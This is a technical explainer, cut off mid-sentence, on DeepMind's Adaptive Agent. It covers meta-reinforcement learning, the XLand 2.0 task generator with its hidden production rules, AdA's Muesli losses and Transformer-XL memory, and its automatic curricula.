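# How DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learns new tasks without changing its weights

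## Learning a task while the weights stay fixed

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is a reinforcement-learning agent that DeepMind introduced in January 2023. It steers an avatar through a simulated three-dimensional world of plateaus, walls and coloured objects to reach a goal, such as holding a black cube. Often the world contains no black cube at the start, and the agent has to find out by experiment which objects combine into one. It gets several short attempts at the same task, and on most tasks it scores higher after a few attempts than on the first. The weights of its neural network, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed across these attempts, and only the contents of its memory change. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA on a pool of billions of computer-generated tasks and tested it on tasks outside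 that pool.

### Policies, rewards and memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the research that led to AdA, uses a racing game as an example. The state of the game is the track, the car's speed and the time since the start, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The reward is one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise. A discount factor, a number slightly below one, shrinks rewards the later they come, so a fast finish is worth more than a slow one. AdA instead earns reward on every frame in which its goal holds, so it gains by reaching the goal early and keeping it satisfied.

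The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. When the policy is a neural network, the weights determine the rule, and training adjusts them so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. This works, but it takes a lot of experience. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported that mastering a single Atari game took nearly 40 days of continuous play, compared with two hours for a human player. They attributed the difference to the lack of a good prior, meaning that the network starts each new game with no knowledge of how games usually work.

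The racing example is easier than most tasks because the agent observes everything that matters. AdA, by contrast, gets a first-person image of 72 by 96 pixels, so a wall can hide the object it needs. The world's production rules, which remove certain objects and create others when some condition holds, may also be hidden. Researchers call this partial observation, and it means the current image is not enough to act on. A good policy has to depend on the history of what the agent saw, what it did, and what reward followed.

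The network keeps the history in its memory. In a recurrent network, the older design, memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and feeds back to itself. In a Transformer, the design AdA uses, memory is a store of the network's own earlier activity, from which the network picks out what is relevant to the current step. In both designs, two copies of a network with identical weights will act differently if their memories differ. Learning can therefore change the weights, which shift a little at a time over billions of steps, or the memory, which can change completely in one step.

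Some neuroscientists think that brains divide learning in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment by Hattori and colleagues in which an animal learned a task where the rewarded choice kept switching. Improvement across sessions depended on synaptic changes in one region of the frontal cortex, while improvement within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

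### Two loops

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains a network's weights slowly so that it can learn new tasks quickly while the weights stay fixed. In November 2016, two groups proposed the version that AdA inherits: Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). During training, the agent attempts a task drawn at random from a large family several times in a row. At every step, the network receives its previous action and previous reward along with the new observation. Its memory is cleared before the next task is drawn. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole run of attempts, averaged over tasks.

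Written out, with $\theta$ for the weights, $m$ for a task from the family $\mathcal{D}$, $k$ for the number of attempts and $T$ for the steps in each, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{kT-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,x_t).$$

Here $x_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the observation, action and reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The outer loop changes $\theta$. In the inner loop, $\theta$ stays fixed while the history to the right of the bar grows and the action probabilities shift with it. After training, the outer loop can be switched off and the inner loop keeps running. Wang and colleagues did this by setting the learning rate to zero before they tested their agents on new tasks.

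Hoppmann and Scholz contrast this approach with gradient-based meta-learning methods such as MAML, the best-known example, in which training finds a good starting point and the weights then change by a few steps on each new task. They count RL² as the first landmark of the memory-based family, to which AdA belongs.

Each of AdA's attempts at a task is called a trial and lasts 10 to 40 seconds. A series of trials on one task is called an episode. (Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) After each trial, the objects and the avatar return to their starting positions. AdA's memory must persist through this reset because it holds the only record of what the agent has learned about the task. Trying an unfamiliar object often reduces reward in the current trial and increases it only in a later one. If the training objective stopped at the end of each trial, the outer loop would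 not favour such exploration. Bauer and colleagues therefore apply the discount factor across trial boundaries and clear AdA's memory only between episodes.

Duan and colleagues describe the outer loop's problem by treating the identity of the task as one more thing the agent cannot see. Learning a new task is then acting well under partial observation, with each reward giving evidence about which task it is. They trace the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum in 1960. In principle the problem has a best solution, called Bayes-optimal behaviour, which does as well as possible on average given the family of tasks and everything observed so far. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest families, so one might train a network to approximate it.

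The 2016 experiments showed promise at small scale. Both groups used bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several levers with unknown payout rates. With 5 levers and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected 78.7 units of reward on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a calculation designed to give the best choices in such problems, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the index's 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better procedure than the one it had learned from reward, so the weak point was the outer-loop training.

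They also tested agents in mazes that the agents saw only through a camera view. In small mazes, the agents took an average of 52 steps to find the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second, when their memory could hold the route. The agents did not improve on further attempts, and they sometimes searched again for a target they had already found.

Wang and colleagues were more concerned with what kind of learner training produces. They adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Harlow, who showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The first choice can only be a guess, but its outcome shows which object hides the food, and practised monkeys chose correctly from then on. Trained networks did the same with pairs of photographs they had not seen in training, with their weights frozen. In another test, one lever gave a small reward whose size revealed which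 of the other ten levers gave the largest. The agent learned to pull the informative lever once, despite its smaller reward, and then pull the best lever every time. The algorithm that trained the weights does not include this strategy. The inner loop also needs feedback. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input in the bandit tasks, performance fell to chance.

"Learning to Reinforcement Learn" showed that agents trained on levers with linked payouts (if one was good, the other was bad) did better on linked levers than agents trained on independent ones, and worse on independent levers. The inner loop, which is the learning that happens while the weights stay fixed, is efficient because it is fitted to the tasks used in training. How general AdA's inner loop can be therefore depends on how broad its family of training tasks is.

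### Three spheres and one reach

Bauer and colleagues wrote 58 test tasks by hand, which they call probe tasks. One of them, "3 spheres jumbled", shows the inner loop in its simplest form. The world contains three spheres, and holding one of them creates the goal object, but the player is not told which. A trial lasts ten seconds, long enough to reach only one sphere. Each new trial restores the same layout, apart from the direction the avatar faces, so the same sphere works in every trial.

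With nothing to go on, the first choice succeeds with probability 1/3. In the second trial, a player with perfect memory has either found the right sphere already (probability 1/3) or has ruled one out (probability 2/3) and picks between the remaining two. That gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

By the third trial, success is certain because two failures leave only one candidate. A player whose memory was erased at each reset would have a 1/3 chance of success on every trial. Bauer and colleagues' few-shot tests of AdA ran for up to 13 trials, though a separate experiment ran longer. Over 13 trials, a player with perfect memory would succeed 12 times on average, while a player with no memory would average between 4 and 5 successes.

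An agent that remembers only the previous trial also scores 2/3 in the second trial. In the third, it can no longer rule out the sphere it tried in the first, so if it has failed twice it must choose between two options, and its overall success rate is 5/6. We therefore can't tell from rising scores alone how much of the history an agent is using.

(These fractions are averages over which sphere is the right one. On any single version of the task, a player that always tries the left sphere first will succeed or fail on the first trial every time.)

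The example also shows what is stored in the weights and what is stored in memory. The strategy of trying something new after a failure and repeating a success is useful across thousands of tasks, so training with reward over many tasks can build it into the weights. The fact that the left sphere did nothing applies to only one task, so it belongs in memory. An engineer could write the elimination procedure in a few lines of code, but in meta-RL the agent learns it through training.

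Most probe tasks require more than elimination. On the project's website, Bauer and colleagues show four that AdA can't tell apart at the first step, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. One requires bringing together two objects of matching colour. Another requires triggering three rules, and a third contains two dead ends that make the task unsolvable. AdA can't know from prior training which of the four it is in, so it has to act and see what happens.

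### In-context learning and AdA's claim

In-context learning means improving at a task by using what is in the network's input or memory, with no change to its weights. The term is most familiar from large language models, which are first trained to predict the next piece of text. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, then a fourth English word alone, such a model will tend to continue with the French for the fourth. The examples improve its performance only while they are in the prompt. By this definition, RL² also learns in context, using its memory. The person who writes a prompt supplies the examples, but an agent like AdA has to collect its own by experimenting, and a badly chosen experiment can use up the trial.

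Bauer and colleagues claim that training a reinforcement-learning agent at scale "leads to a general in-context learning algorithm" that adapts to new 3D problems "as quickly as humans". The networks in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments had 48 recurrent units, while the two versions of AdA have 353 million and 533 million parameters. Between the two studies, meta-RL had struggled wherever rewards were rare and tasks varied widely. On Alchemy, a benchmark that inspired AdA's production rules, an earlier agent with a small Transformer did barely better than a random heuristic. Bauer and colleagues credit their result to a very broad family of tasks, a large attention-based memory and an automatic curriculum that keeps choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability.

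The claim about speed is easier to check, because people can be given the same tasks. It is harder to check whether the agent has learned a general algorithm. Generality depends on how far from the training tasks the agent still learns. Calling it an algorithm is a claim about what happens inside the network, and rising scores are only indirect evidence of that.

How closely does a learning procedure that a network acquires through reward resemble the in-context learning of language models, which are trained to predict text? And if training can produce a learning procedure that nobody wrote, does that make it more likely that training can also produce an optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for options that score well on an objective of its own?

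## XLand 2.0, the space of tasks

All of AdA's tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment that generates tasks automatically. It extends XLand, which Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). DeepMind's blog post about the first version, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), explains the motive. AlphaZero beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it trained separately on each game. An agent that can handle many games needs to practise on far more games than people could write by hand, so XLand assembles them from parts.

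### Worlds, goals and rewards

A task consists of a world, a game, and the policies of any other players, called co-players. The world is the physical starting state: the terrain, the objects on it, and the places where the players begin. A program builds the terrain by filling a grid with tiles, such as ramps and floors of different heights, so that neighbouring tiles connect. It keeps the largest connected area, stretches the tiles by random amounts and scatters objects over the terrain. Stooke and colleagues estimated that a grid of nine by nine tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. A player can drop off a ledge that it can't climb back up, so a wrong turn can waste the rest of a trial.

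The game consists of a goal for each player and a set of production rules. A goal is a statement about the world that is either true or false at any moment, such as "the player is holding a black cube". XLand 2.0 builds these statements from five predicates:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| near(a, b) | a and b are at most one metre apart |
| touching(a, b) | a and b are in contact |
| hold(a, b) | player a is holding b |
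| see(a, b) | player a can see b or, if a is an object, no other object blocks the straight line between a and b |
| not(p) | the predicate p is false |

Objects come in four shapes (wall, cube, sphere and pyramid) and three colours (black, purple and yellow), which makes twelve kinds.

The agent earns reward on every frame in which its goal holds and none otherwise, even when it gets closer to the goal. A trial ends only when its time runs out. The world runs at 30 frames per second and AdA observes every fourth frame, so a 40-second trial has 300 steps. An agent that satisfies its goal after 10 seconds and keeps it satisfied is in a rewarding state for 225 of those steps, compared with 75 for an agent that takes 30 seconds.

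### Production rules and how tasks hide them

In the first XLand, tasks differed in their terrain, co-players and goals, but objects behaved the same way in every task. Each player could read its own goal, and a skilled agent could often succeed at an unfamiliar game by applying abilities it already had. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which change what happens when objects meet and can differ in every game.

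A production rule has a condition, which is one of the predicates above, and a list of objects to create. When the condition becomes true, the environment removes the objects named in it and creates the ones on the list. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. If the list is empty, the objects just disappear. The player can trigger a rule by accident, such as by carrying a sphere past the wrong cube. Because the rule removes the objects that triggered it, the player often can't undo a mistake until the next trial resets the world.

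Bauer and colleagues also simplified XLand's goals. In the 2021 version, a goal could join several statements with "and" and "or", or refer to floors of a given colour. Goals in XLand 2.0 contain a single predicate or its negation, and the designers use chains of rules to create tasks with several steps or several solutions. Stooke and colleagues gave their agents a single two-minute attempt at each task, whereas AdA gets several short trials.

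A task can show its rules to the player in full, or it can hide them in one of three ways:

- It can hide an entire rule, so that the player knows the rule exists but not its condition or what it creates.
- It can hide one kind of object wherever that object appears in the rules. The task numbers hidden objects, so the player can tell when the same unknown object appears in two rules.
- It can hide the predicate in a condition. The player then knows which objects matter but not whether they have to touch, come near each other, or do something else. Hidden predicates have numbers too.

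A player that can read every rule can plan a solution before moving, but if the rules are hidden, it has to experiment, as in the four look-alike probe tasks described earlier.

In "Wrong pair disappears", one of the hand-written probe tasks, the goal is to hold a black cube, which doesn't exist at the start. Two completely hidden rules apply. One creates the black cube, and the other destroys objects the player needs to create it. The terrain makes the search harder because it has one-way drops and limits how far the player can see. A player who triggers the destructive rule can't succeed in that trial, but it has learned which combination to avoid, and the next trial restores the objects. The player therefore has more reason to be careful about what it tries than in "3 spheres jumbled", where a wrong choice only wastes time.

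A second version of the task hides only the input objects of the two rules. The player can read that some pair of objects will produce a black cube and what the pair has to do, but not which objects they are. The player still has to search for the right pair, but with fewer possibilities to consider.

Time limits matter as well, because if trials were long enough, an agent could test every combination in every trial and would never need to remember anything. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a later grid world for meta-RL with XLand-style rules and goals, sets a default limit of three steps for each square of the grid, which Nikulin and colleagues intend to be too few for brute force.

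A memorised solution also fails when the rules change from one episode to the next. In the XLand-MiniGrid experiments in *CODE-SHARP* (2026), the rules for combining objects change every episode. OMNI, which pursues fixed sequences of target states, performed considerably worse than another method, ELLM, probably because a fixed sequence can't fit rules that keep changing.

### How the generator builds a task

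An invented example shows how the generator builds a single-player game.

The generator first picks a random goal, such as the player holding a black cube. Each goal consists of a predicate, which the generator may negate, and two things that the predicate relates. Because the goal changes from task to task, the agent has to act on the description it receives and can't succeed by always pursuing the same object.

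Next, the generator adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. In the example, the chain has two rules. Bringing a purple sphere near a yellow cube creates a black pyramid and a yellow sphere, and making those two touch creates the black cube. The agent earns nothing for the pyramid, so during training it has to discover a sequence of actions before it gets any reward, which is harder when the chain is longer.

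The world starts with the inputs of the first rule, here the purple sphere and the yellow cube, plus up to ten distractors, which are objects that play no part in the goal or the chain. With ten distractors there are 12 objects and 66 possible pairs. That is too many to test in a trial of at most 40 seconds, so the agent does better if it chooses its experiments well and remembers their results.

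The generator then adds dead-end rules. These rules can be triggered by distractors or by objects that the player needs, but they create only distractors. In the example, bringing the yellow cube near a purple cube could turn both into a black sphere, which would leave the player unable to start the chain. Bauer and colleagues added dead ends to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it can.

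Finally, the generator chooses at random which of the three hiding methods to use and which parts of the rules to hide. If it hid the yellow cube, the example would look like this:

| Rule | Condition and result | What the player can read |
|---|---|---|
| First link in the chain | purple sphere near yellow cube → black pyramid, yellow sphere | purple sphere near hidden object 1 → black pyramid, yellow sphere |
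| Second link in the chain | black pyramid touching yellow sphere → black cube | the same, in full |
| Dead end | yellow cube near purple cube → black sphere | hidden object 1 near purple cube → black sphere |

The player can work out most of the plan by reading the visible rules, including that the purple cube is dangerous to hidden object 1. It has to experiment to find out which object that is. Other tasks reveal more or less, so the agent has to learn both to use the rules it can read and to discover the others by experiment.

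For two-player tasks, the generator starts from a single-player game and replaces some references to the first player with references to the second. Both players get the same goal, but the generator chooses separately what to hide from each, so one may know a rule that the other has to discover. Only multi-agent AdA trained on these tasks, which made up half of its training mixture. In some of its tasks, certain objects are frozen in place, so the players have to bring other objects to them.

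### How many tasks there are

Bauer and colleagues estimate that the goals and rules alone allow at least $10^{40}$ different tasks, before counting different terrains. Most of this number comes from the rules. The estimate assumes 12 kinds of object and seven predicates (more than the five in the table, perhaps because it counts some negated ones separately). That gives 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 possible conditions. If a rule creates three objects, there are $12^3$ = 1,728 ways to choose them in order. A game with five such rules then has

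$$(1{,}008 \times 1{,}728)^5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{31}$$

possible rule sets. The choice of goal, starting objects and hidden parts multiplies this further. The total describes what the rule format can express, so it probably includes a great many games that nobody could solve.

AdA trained on a much smaller sample, which Bauer and colleagues generated in advance. They made a pool of 200 million tasks by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Single-agent AdA used the larger pool.

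The pool of 25 billion tasks contains only 500,000 different combinations of goal and rules, because every game appears in all 50,000 worlds. That is fewer than the roughly 700,000 games on which Stooke and colleagues trained AdA's predecessor in 2021, but each game now has its own rules for AdA to discover.

### What the agent observes

At each step, AdA receives:

- a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels from the avatar's point of view
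- whether it is holding an object, how far away the object is, and how hard the avatar is gripping it
- the goal, encoded as six numbers: whether it is negated, which predicate it uses, and the shape and colour of each of the two objects
- up to 16 production rules, each encoded as 26 numbers, with special codes in place of the hidden parts
- its previous action and previous reward
- how many trials remain, how much time is left in the current trial and before the last one, and how long the trials are.

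AdA receives the goal and rules as codes but sees the objects only as pixels. During training, it has to learn what the object with the code for a black cube looks like on screen. The input includes no signal when a rule fires, so AdA has to infer this from objects vanishing or appearing, or from starting to earn reward.

The first XLand did not include reward in what the agent observed. AdA needs reward as evidence about the task, as the bandit agents of Wang and colleagues did. In principle, AdA could also use the number of remaining trials to decide how much to explore, since what it learns from a risky experiment is more useful when many trials remain.

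### What "held out" means

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator that made the training tasks. They used terrain layouts that did not appear in training and rejected any test game whose goal and rules matched those of a training game.

By this standard, a game that differs from a training game only in the colour of one object counts as unseen. Stooke and colleagues separated their validation tasks from their test tasks by a wider margin, excluding every game and world within a certain distance of the test set. The parts of AdA's test games are also familiar. The larger training pool has about a thousand possible goals and 500,000 games, so each goal appears roughly 500 times on average, combined with different rules. High scores on the test tasks would show that AdA can work out new combinations of familiar parts in unfamiliar terrain, but not that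 it can learn a new kind of task.

People designed the 58 probe tasks to require particular behaviours. Some closely resemble the generator's output. "Wrong pair disappears" has one useful rule, one dead end and full hiding, all of which the generator produces routinely. Others are unusual. In "Push, don't lift", two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, although the vast majority of training tasks require lifting. The player has to discover that it can push the objects with its body instead.

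Even the unusual probe tasks use the same simulator, objects and predicates as the training tasks. The input format allows rules with up to three conditions, but every rule in AdA's training and test tasks has only one. AdA was therefore not tested on rules with several conditions, which would have been new to it, such as a rule that fires only when the player holds one object while standing near another.

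## How the agent is trained

AdA trains on experience it generates itself. Thousands of copies of the agent, called actors, attempt XLand 2.0 tasks at the same time and record their observations, actions and rewards. A separate program, the learner, gathers these recordings and uses them to adjust one shared set of weights. The actors then continue playing with the updated weights.

The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists 12,000 actors for each learner. Each batch of training data contains 144 recordings of 80 steps. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so a recording covers just under 11 seconds of play, which is slightly longer than the shortest trials and about a quarter as long as the longest. Because a training episode can last four minutes, the learner works on fragments, which AdA's memory and its predictions of future reward have to connect.

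### From an image to an action

Take the invented two-rule task from the previous section, and suppose that AdA is in its second trial and is carrying the purple sphere towards the yellow cube to trigger the first rule. At each step, the network does the following:

1. A convolutional network, a standard design that applies the same small filters all over an image, compresses the camera view into 256 numbers. Two small networks compress the goal into 8 numbers and the production rules into 256.
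2. Another small network merges these with the remaining inputs, such as the previous action, the previous reward and the time left. The result is a single vector, which in single-agent AdA contains 1,536 numbers.
3. The vector enters a Transformer with six layers. The Transformer combines it with stored activity from earlier steps, which is how a failed experiment in the first trial can affect what AdA does now.
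4. From the Transformer's output, a policy head computes the action probabilities. The action has six parts, and each part gets its own set of probabilities. A value head estimates the value of the situation, meaning the discounted sum of the reward still to come.

An actor only picks an action from the probabilities and waits for the next image. The learner runs the same network over the recorded steps and adds a component that predicts what happens next.

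### Three losses and a half-second model

The learner uses Muesli, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues introduced in *Muesli* (2021). It combines policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, with a learned model of what follows each action. On Atari games, Muesli matched MuZero's latest results at the time without deep search, whereas MuZero searches through possible futures with its own learned model.

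AdA's model is a small recurrent network that starts from the Transformer's output at step $t$. It predicts the reward, the value and the action probabilities at that step and at each of the next four. Four steps are about half a second. The learner compares the predictions with what happened in the recording and computes three losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_r^t=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\big(\hat r_i^t-r_{t+i}\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_v^t=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\big(\hat v_i^t-G_{t+i}\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi^t=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}^{t+i}\,\big\|\,\hat\pi_i^t\big).$$

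The symbols have these meanings:

- $i$ counts how many steps ahead the prediction looks. At $i=0$ it concerns the current step.
- $\hat r_i^t$ is the reward that the model predicts, at step $t$, for $i$ steps later. $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that the actor received.
- $\hat v_i^t$ is the predicted value, and $G_{t+i}$ is the target for it. The target combines recorded rewards with the model's own estimates of what comes after them.
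- $\hat\pi_i^t$ is the predicted set of action probabilities, and $\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}^{t+i}$ is an improved version of the policy that serves as its target.
- $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ measures how far the probabilities $q$ are from the target $p$. It is zero when the two are the same.

(The equations use squared errors, but the value and reward heads output probabilities for 601 ranges of values instead of a single number, so the code probably uses a slightly different formula.)

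The reward loss is the simplest, because the recording contains the actual rewards. The value loss is harder, because a recording stops after 80 steps and reward may come later. The learner therefore uses a method called Retrace, which adds up the recorded rewards and uses the model's estimates for later ones. Retrace also corrects for the recorded actions having come from a slightly older version of the policy.

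The policy loss needs a target that is better than the current policy. The learner first estimates how good an action is by using the model to look one step ahead, adding the predicted reward to the discounted predicted value of what follows. It then subtracts the value of the current situation. The difference is the action's advantage, which is positive if the action is better than what the agent usually does there. The learner rescales the advantages, limits them to a fixed range, and reweights the policy:

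$$\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(a))\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{adv}(a)$ is the rescaled advantage of action $a$, and $\mathrm{clip}$ applies the limit. Suppose AdA gives two actions a probability of 50% each, and their rescaled advantages are +1 and −1. The first probability is multiplied by $e\approx 2.72$ and the second by $1/e\approx 0.37$, so the normalized target probabilities are 88% and 12%. Because of the limit, one extreme estimate can't push the target all the way to a single action. The prior $\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}$ is mostly the current policy, with 3% from the older policy that produced the recording and 0.3% from random choice, which keeps every action's probability above zero.

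Muesli adds an ordinary policy-gradient loss for the immediate action. The conference version gives the value, reward and CMPO losses a weight of 1.0 each, and gives what it calls the policy loss, presumably the policy-gradient one, a weight of 3.0. In each training step, the learner adds up the weighted losses over the batch, calculates how each of the network's weights contributed to the total, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, chooses the actors' actions and supplies the estimates for the targets. Without this copy, each update would shift the targets for the next one.

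In the example task, if AdA has often made the black cube after bringing the purple sphere to the yellow cube, the predicted value rises when the two objects meet. The step that brought them together then has a positive advantage, so its probability increases long before the reward arrives. AdA can learn to experiment in the same way. If an experiment in the first trial shows which pair of objects works, the predicted value of all later trials rises, and the network becomes more likely to run such experiments.

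The discount factor, which is 0.99 per step in the conference version, limits how much those later trials count. With 10-second trials, a reward one trial later counts for $0.99^{75}\approx 0.47$ of an immediate one, but with 40-second trials it counts for only $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. The outer loop therefore favors sacrificing reward for information much more when trials are short. AdA usually has little to lose by experimenting in the first trial, because it can't score until it has found the right rules. The discount matters more when AdA must choose between a safe, mediocre option and a risky experiment.

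AdA has a model that predicts only half a second ahead, and it can act without searching through the model's predictions. The model mainly affects how the weights are trained. It provides better targets and makes the Transformer's output carry the information needed to predict reward. Any planning over longer periods, such as deciding which pair of objects to test next, has to happen inside the Transformer.

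### How far back the memory reaches

A Transformer uses its memory through attention. At each step, every layer computes a query from the current activity and compares it with a key for each remembered step. It then averages the corresponding values, giving the most weight to the steps whose keys best match the query. The steps are moments of play in AdA, rather than pieces of text as in a language model.

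An ordinary Transformer has to process its whole input together, and the cost grows with the square of the length. AdA uses Transformer-XL, a variant that saves the inputs to each layer from earlier steps and reuses them. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey of such designs, describes the memory of layer $n$ as

$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}=\big[\,\mathrm{SG}(h_{\tau}^{\,n-1})\circ h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}\,\big].$$

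Here $h_{\tau+1}^{n-1}$ is the activity that the layer below produced for the current segment, $h_{\tau}^{n-1}$ is its saved activity from the previous segment, and $\circ$ joins the two. The keys and values come from the joined sequence, but the queries come only from the current segment. $\mathrm{SG}$ stands for "stop gradient", which means that training doesn't pass corrections back through the saved activity (*Relational Memory Augmented Language Models*, 2022).

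If AdA follows the standard design here, an update can improve how the network uses a memory from 30 seconds ago, but can't directly change what the network stored then. It can correct storage and use together only within one 80-step recording, which lasts 11 seconds. AdA has to learn useful ways of storing events over these short spans, and the same weights then apply them over longer ones. An action can still get credit for rewards that come after the recording ends, through the value estimates described above.

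Each of AdA's layers saves 300 steps, the length of one 40-second trial. The first layer's output can contain information from 300 steps earlier. The second layer can attend to that output 300 steps later, so its own output can contain information from 600 steps back. With six layers the limit is 1,800 steps, which Bauer and colleagues call the effective memory length and describe as theoretical. For anything more than 300 steps back, AdA has only what its lower layers extracted at the time and its higher layers then passed along.

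| Memory | Steps | Playing time | 40-second trials | 10-second trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, directly | 300 | 40 seconds | 1 | 4 |
| Six layers, indirectly | 1,800 | 4 minutes | 6 | 24 |
| Six layers, keeping every fourth step | 7,200 | 16 minutes | 24 | 96 |

AdA's training episodes have one to six trials, and the longest just fits within the 1,800 steps that its memory covers. A test with 13 trials of 40 seconds lasts 3,900 steps and doesn't fit. An agent that is still searching may therefore forget which combinations it has ruled out and test them again. This is less of a problem once it has succeeded, because each time it repeats the solution it puts a fresh copy into memory.

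For longer episodes, Bauer and colleagues tried storing only one step in four, since moments 0.13 seconds apart look almost the same. This lets the agent look back four times as far with no extra attention computation. Something brief, such as two objects vanishing, could happen between stored steps, so a recurrent network first processes every step in order and keeps a running summary of recent history. Each stored step therefore also describes the ones skipped before it. Each layer can look back 1,200 steps directly, and six layers together reach back 7,200. The method was tested on smaller networks, in episodes of up to 24 training trials, and neither of the two final versions of AdA uses it.

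Transformers are often unstable when training starts from reward alone. To reduce this problem, Bauer and colleagues rescale the activity before each layer instead of after it. They also add gates that control the contribution of each feedforward block, the part of a layer that follows attention.

### Comparing AdA with a player that does nothing

Even with this network, AdA would learn little from most of the 25 billion tasks in its pool. At the start of training, a random task with a chain of four hidden rules gives no reward, and the network can't learn which actions were better from a batch without reward. Later, many tasks are too easy for it to learn from. Bauer and colleagues tested two automatic curricula that select tasks of intermediate difficulty.

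No-op filtering extends a procedure that Stooke and colleagues used for AdA's predecessor. "No-op" is short for "no operation", because the filter compares AdA with a player that never acts. For each task drawn from the pool, AdA and this player each play ten one-trial runs, which the learner doesn't train on. The filter accepts the task only if the scores meet all four conditions below. Scores are fractions of the trial's length, so a player that earns reward for 16 seconds of a 40-second trial scores 0.4.

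| Condition | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| The no-op player's best score is at most 1.1 | Tasks that solve themselves |
| AdA scores 0.4 or more in at most five of its ten runs | Tasks that AdA already does well |
| AdA beats the no-op player's best score by 0.01 in at least one run, or falls 0.01 below its worst in at least three | Tasks where AdA's actions make no difference |
| AdA's best and worst scores differ by at least 0.01 | Tasks where every run ends the same way |

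The first condition seems to have no effect at this setting, since a player that earns reward throughout the trial scores only 1.0. This may be deliberate. In two of the probe tasks, the goal already holds at the start and the player has to keep it that way. The second half of the third condition allows such tasks if AdA does worse than a player that stands still.

Suppose the no-op player scores zero in every run, and AdA scores zero in seven runs and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other three. The filter accepts the task because AdA succeeds sometimes but not reliably. If AdA had scored zero in all ten runs, the task would fail the third and fourth conditions. If it had scored between 0.7 and 0.9 every time, the task would fail the second. AdA plays an accepted task for 30 episodes with the full number of trials, and the learner trains on all 30 episodes.

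The filter evaluates each task using single trials, but AdA is meant to improve over several. The filter therefore can't distinguish a task that AdA handles badly from one where the first attempt is always a guess. In "3 spheres jumbled", for example, even a perfect player finds the right sphere in only a third of first trials. If AdA's first choice varies between runs, a task like this could keep passing the filter long after AdA has learned to solve it by the third trial.

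### Prioritised level replay

The second curriculum, prioritised level replay (PLR), judges tasks by the last trial of an episode, and both final versions of AdA use it. It adapts a method that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues presented in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). PLR keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks, each with a score for how much AdA might still learn from it. It then repeatedly does one of two things:

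- With probability 0.8, it draws a new task from the pool and has AdA play it, but doesn't train on the result. If the task scores higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it enters the archive. If the archive is already full, the lowest-scoring task drops out.
- With probability 0.2, it draws a task from the archive and trains AdA on it for 30 trials.

Until its archive contains 900 tasks, PLR only samples new ones. At any moment, AdA trains on about a thousand tasks out of 25 billion, and most draws go toward finding better ones. A task can stay in the archive for as long as its score remains high, whereas no-op filtering uses each accepted task for 30 episodes.

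Scores go out of date as AdA improves. PLR therefore draws tasks from the archive with probability $(1-s)P_S+sP_C$, where $P_S$ favours high scores and $P_C$ favours tasks AdA hasn't played for a while. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes the same two components and explains that the second keeps the estimates from drifting as the policy changes. Bauer and colleagues set both $s$ and the replay probability to 0.2. They chose these settings and the archive size after trying several values of each, including archives of 10,000 and 50,000 tasks.

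The ideal score would be regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a task and what AdA obtains. Nobody knows the best achievable reward on billions of generated tasks, so PLR uses an error in AdA's own predictions:

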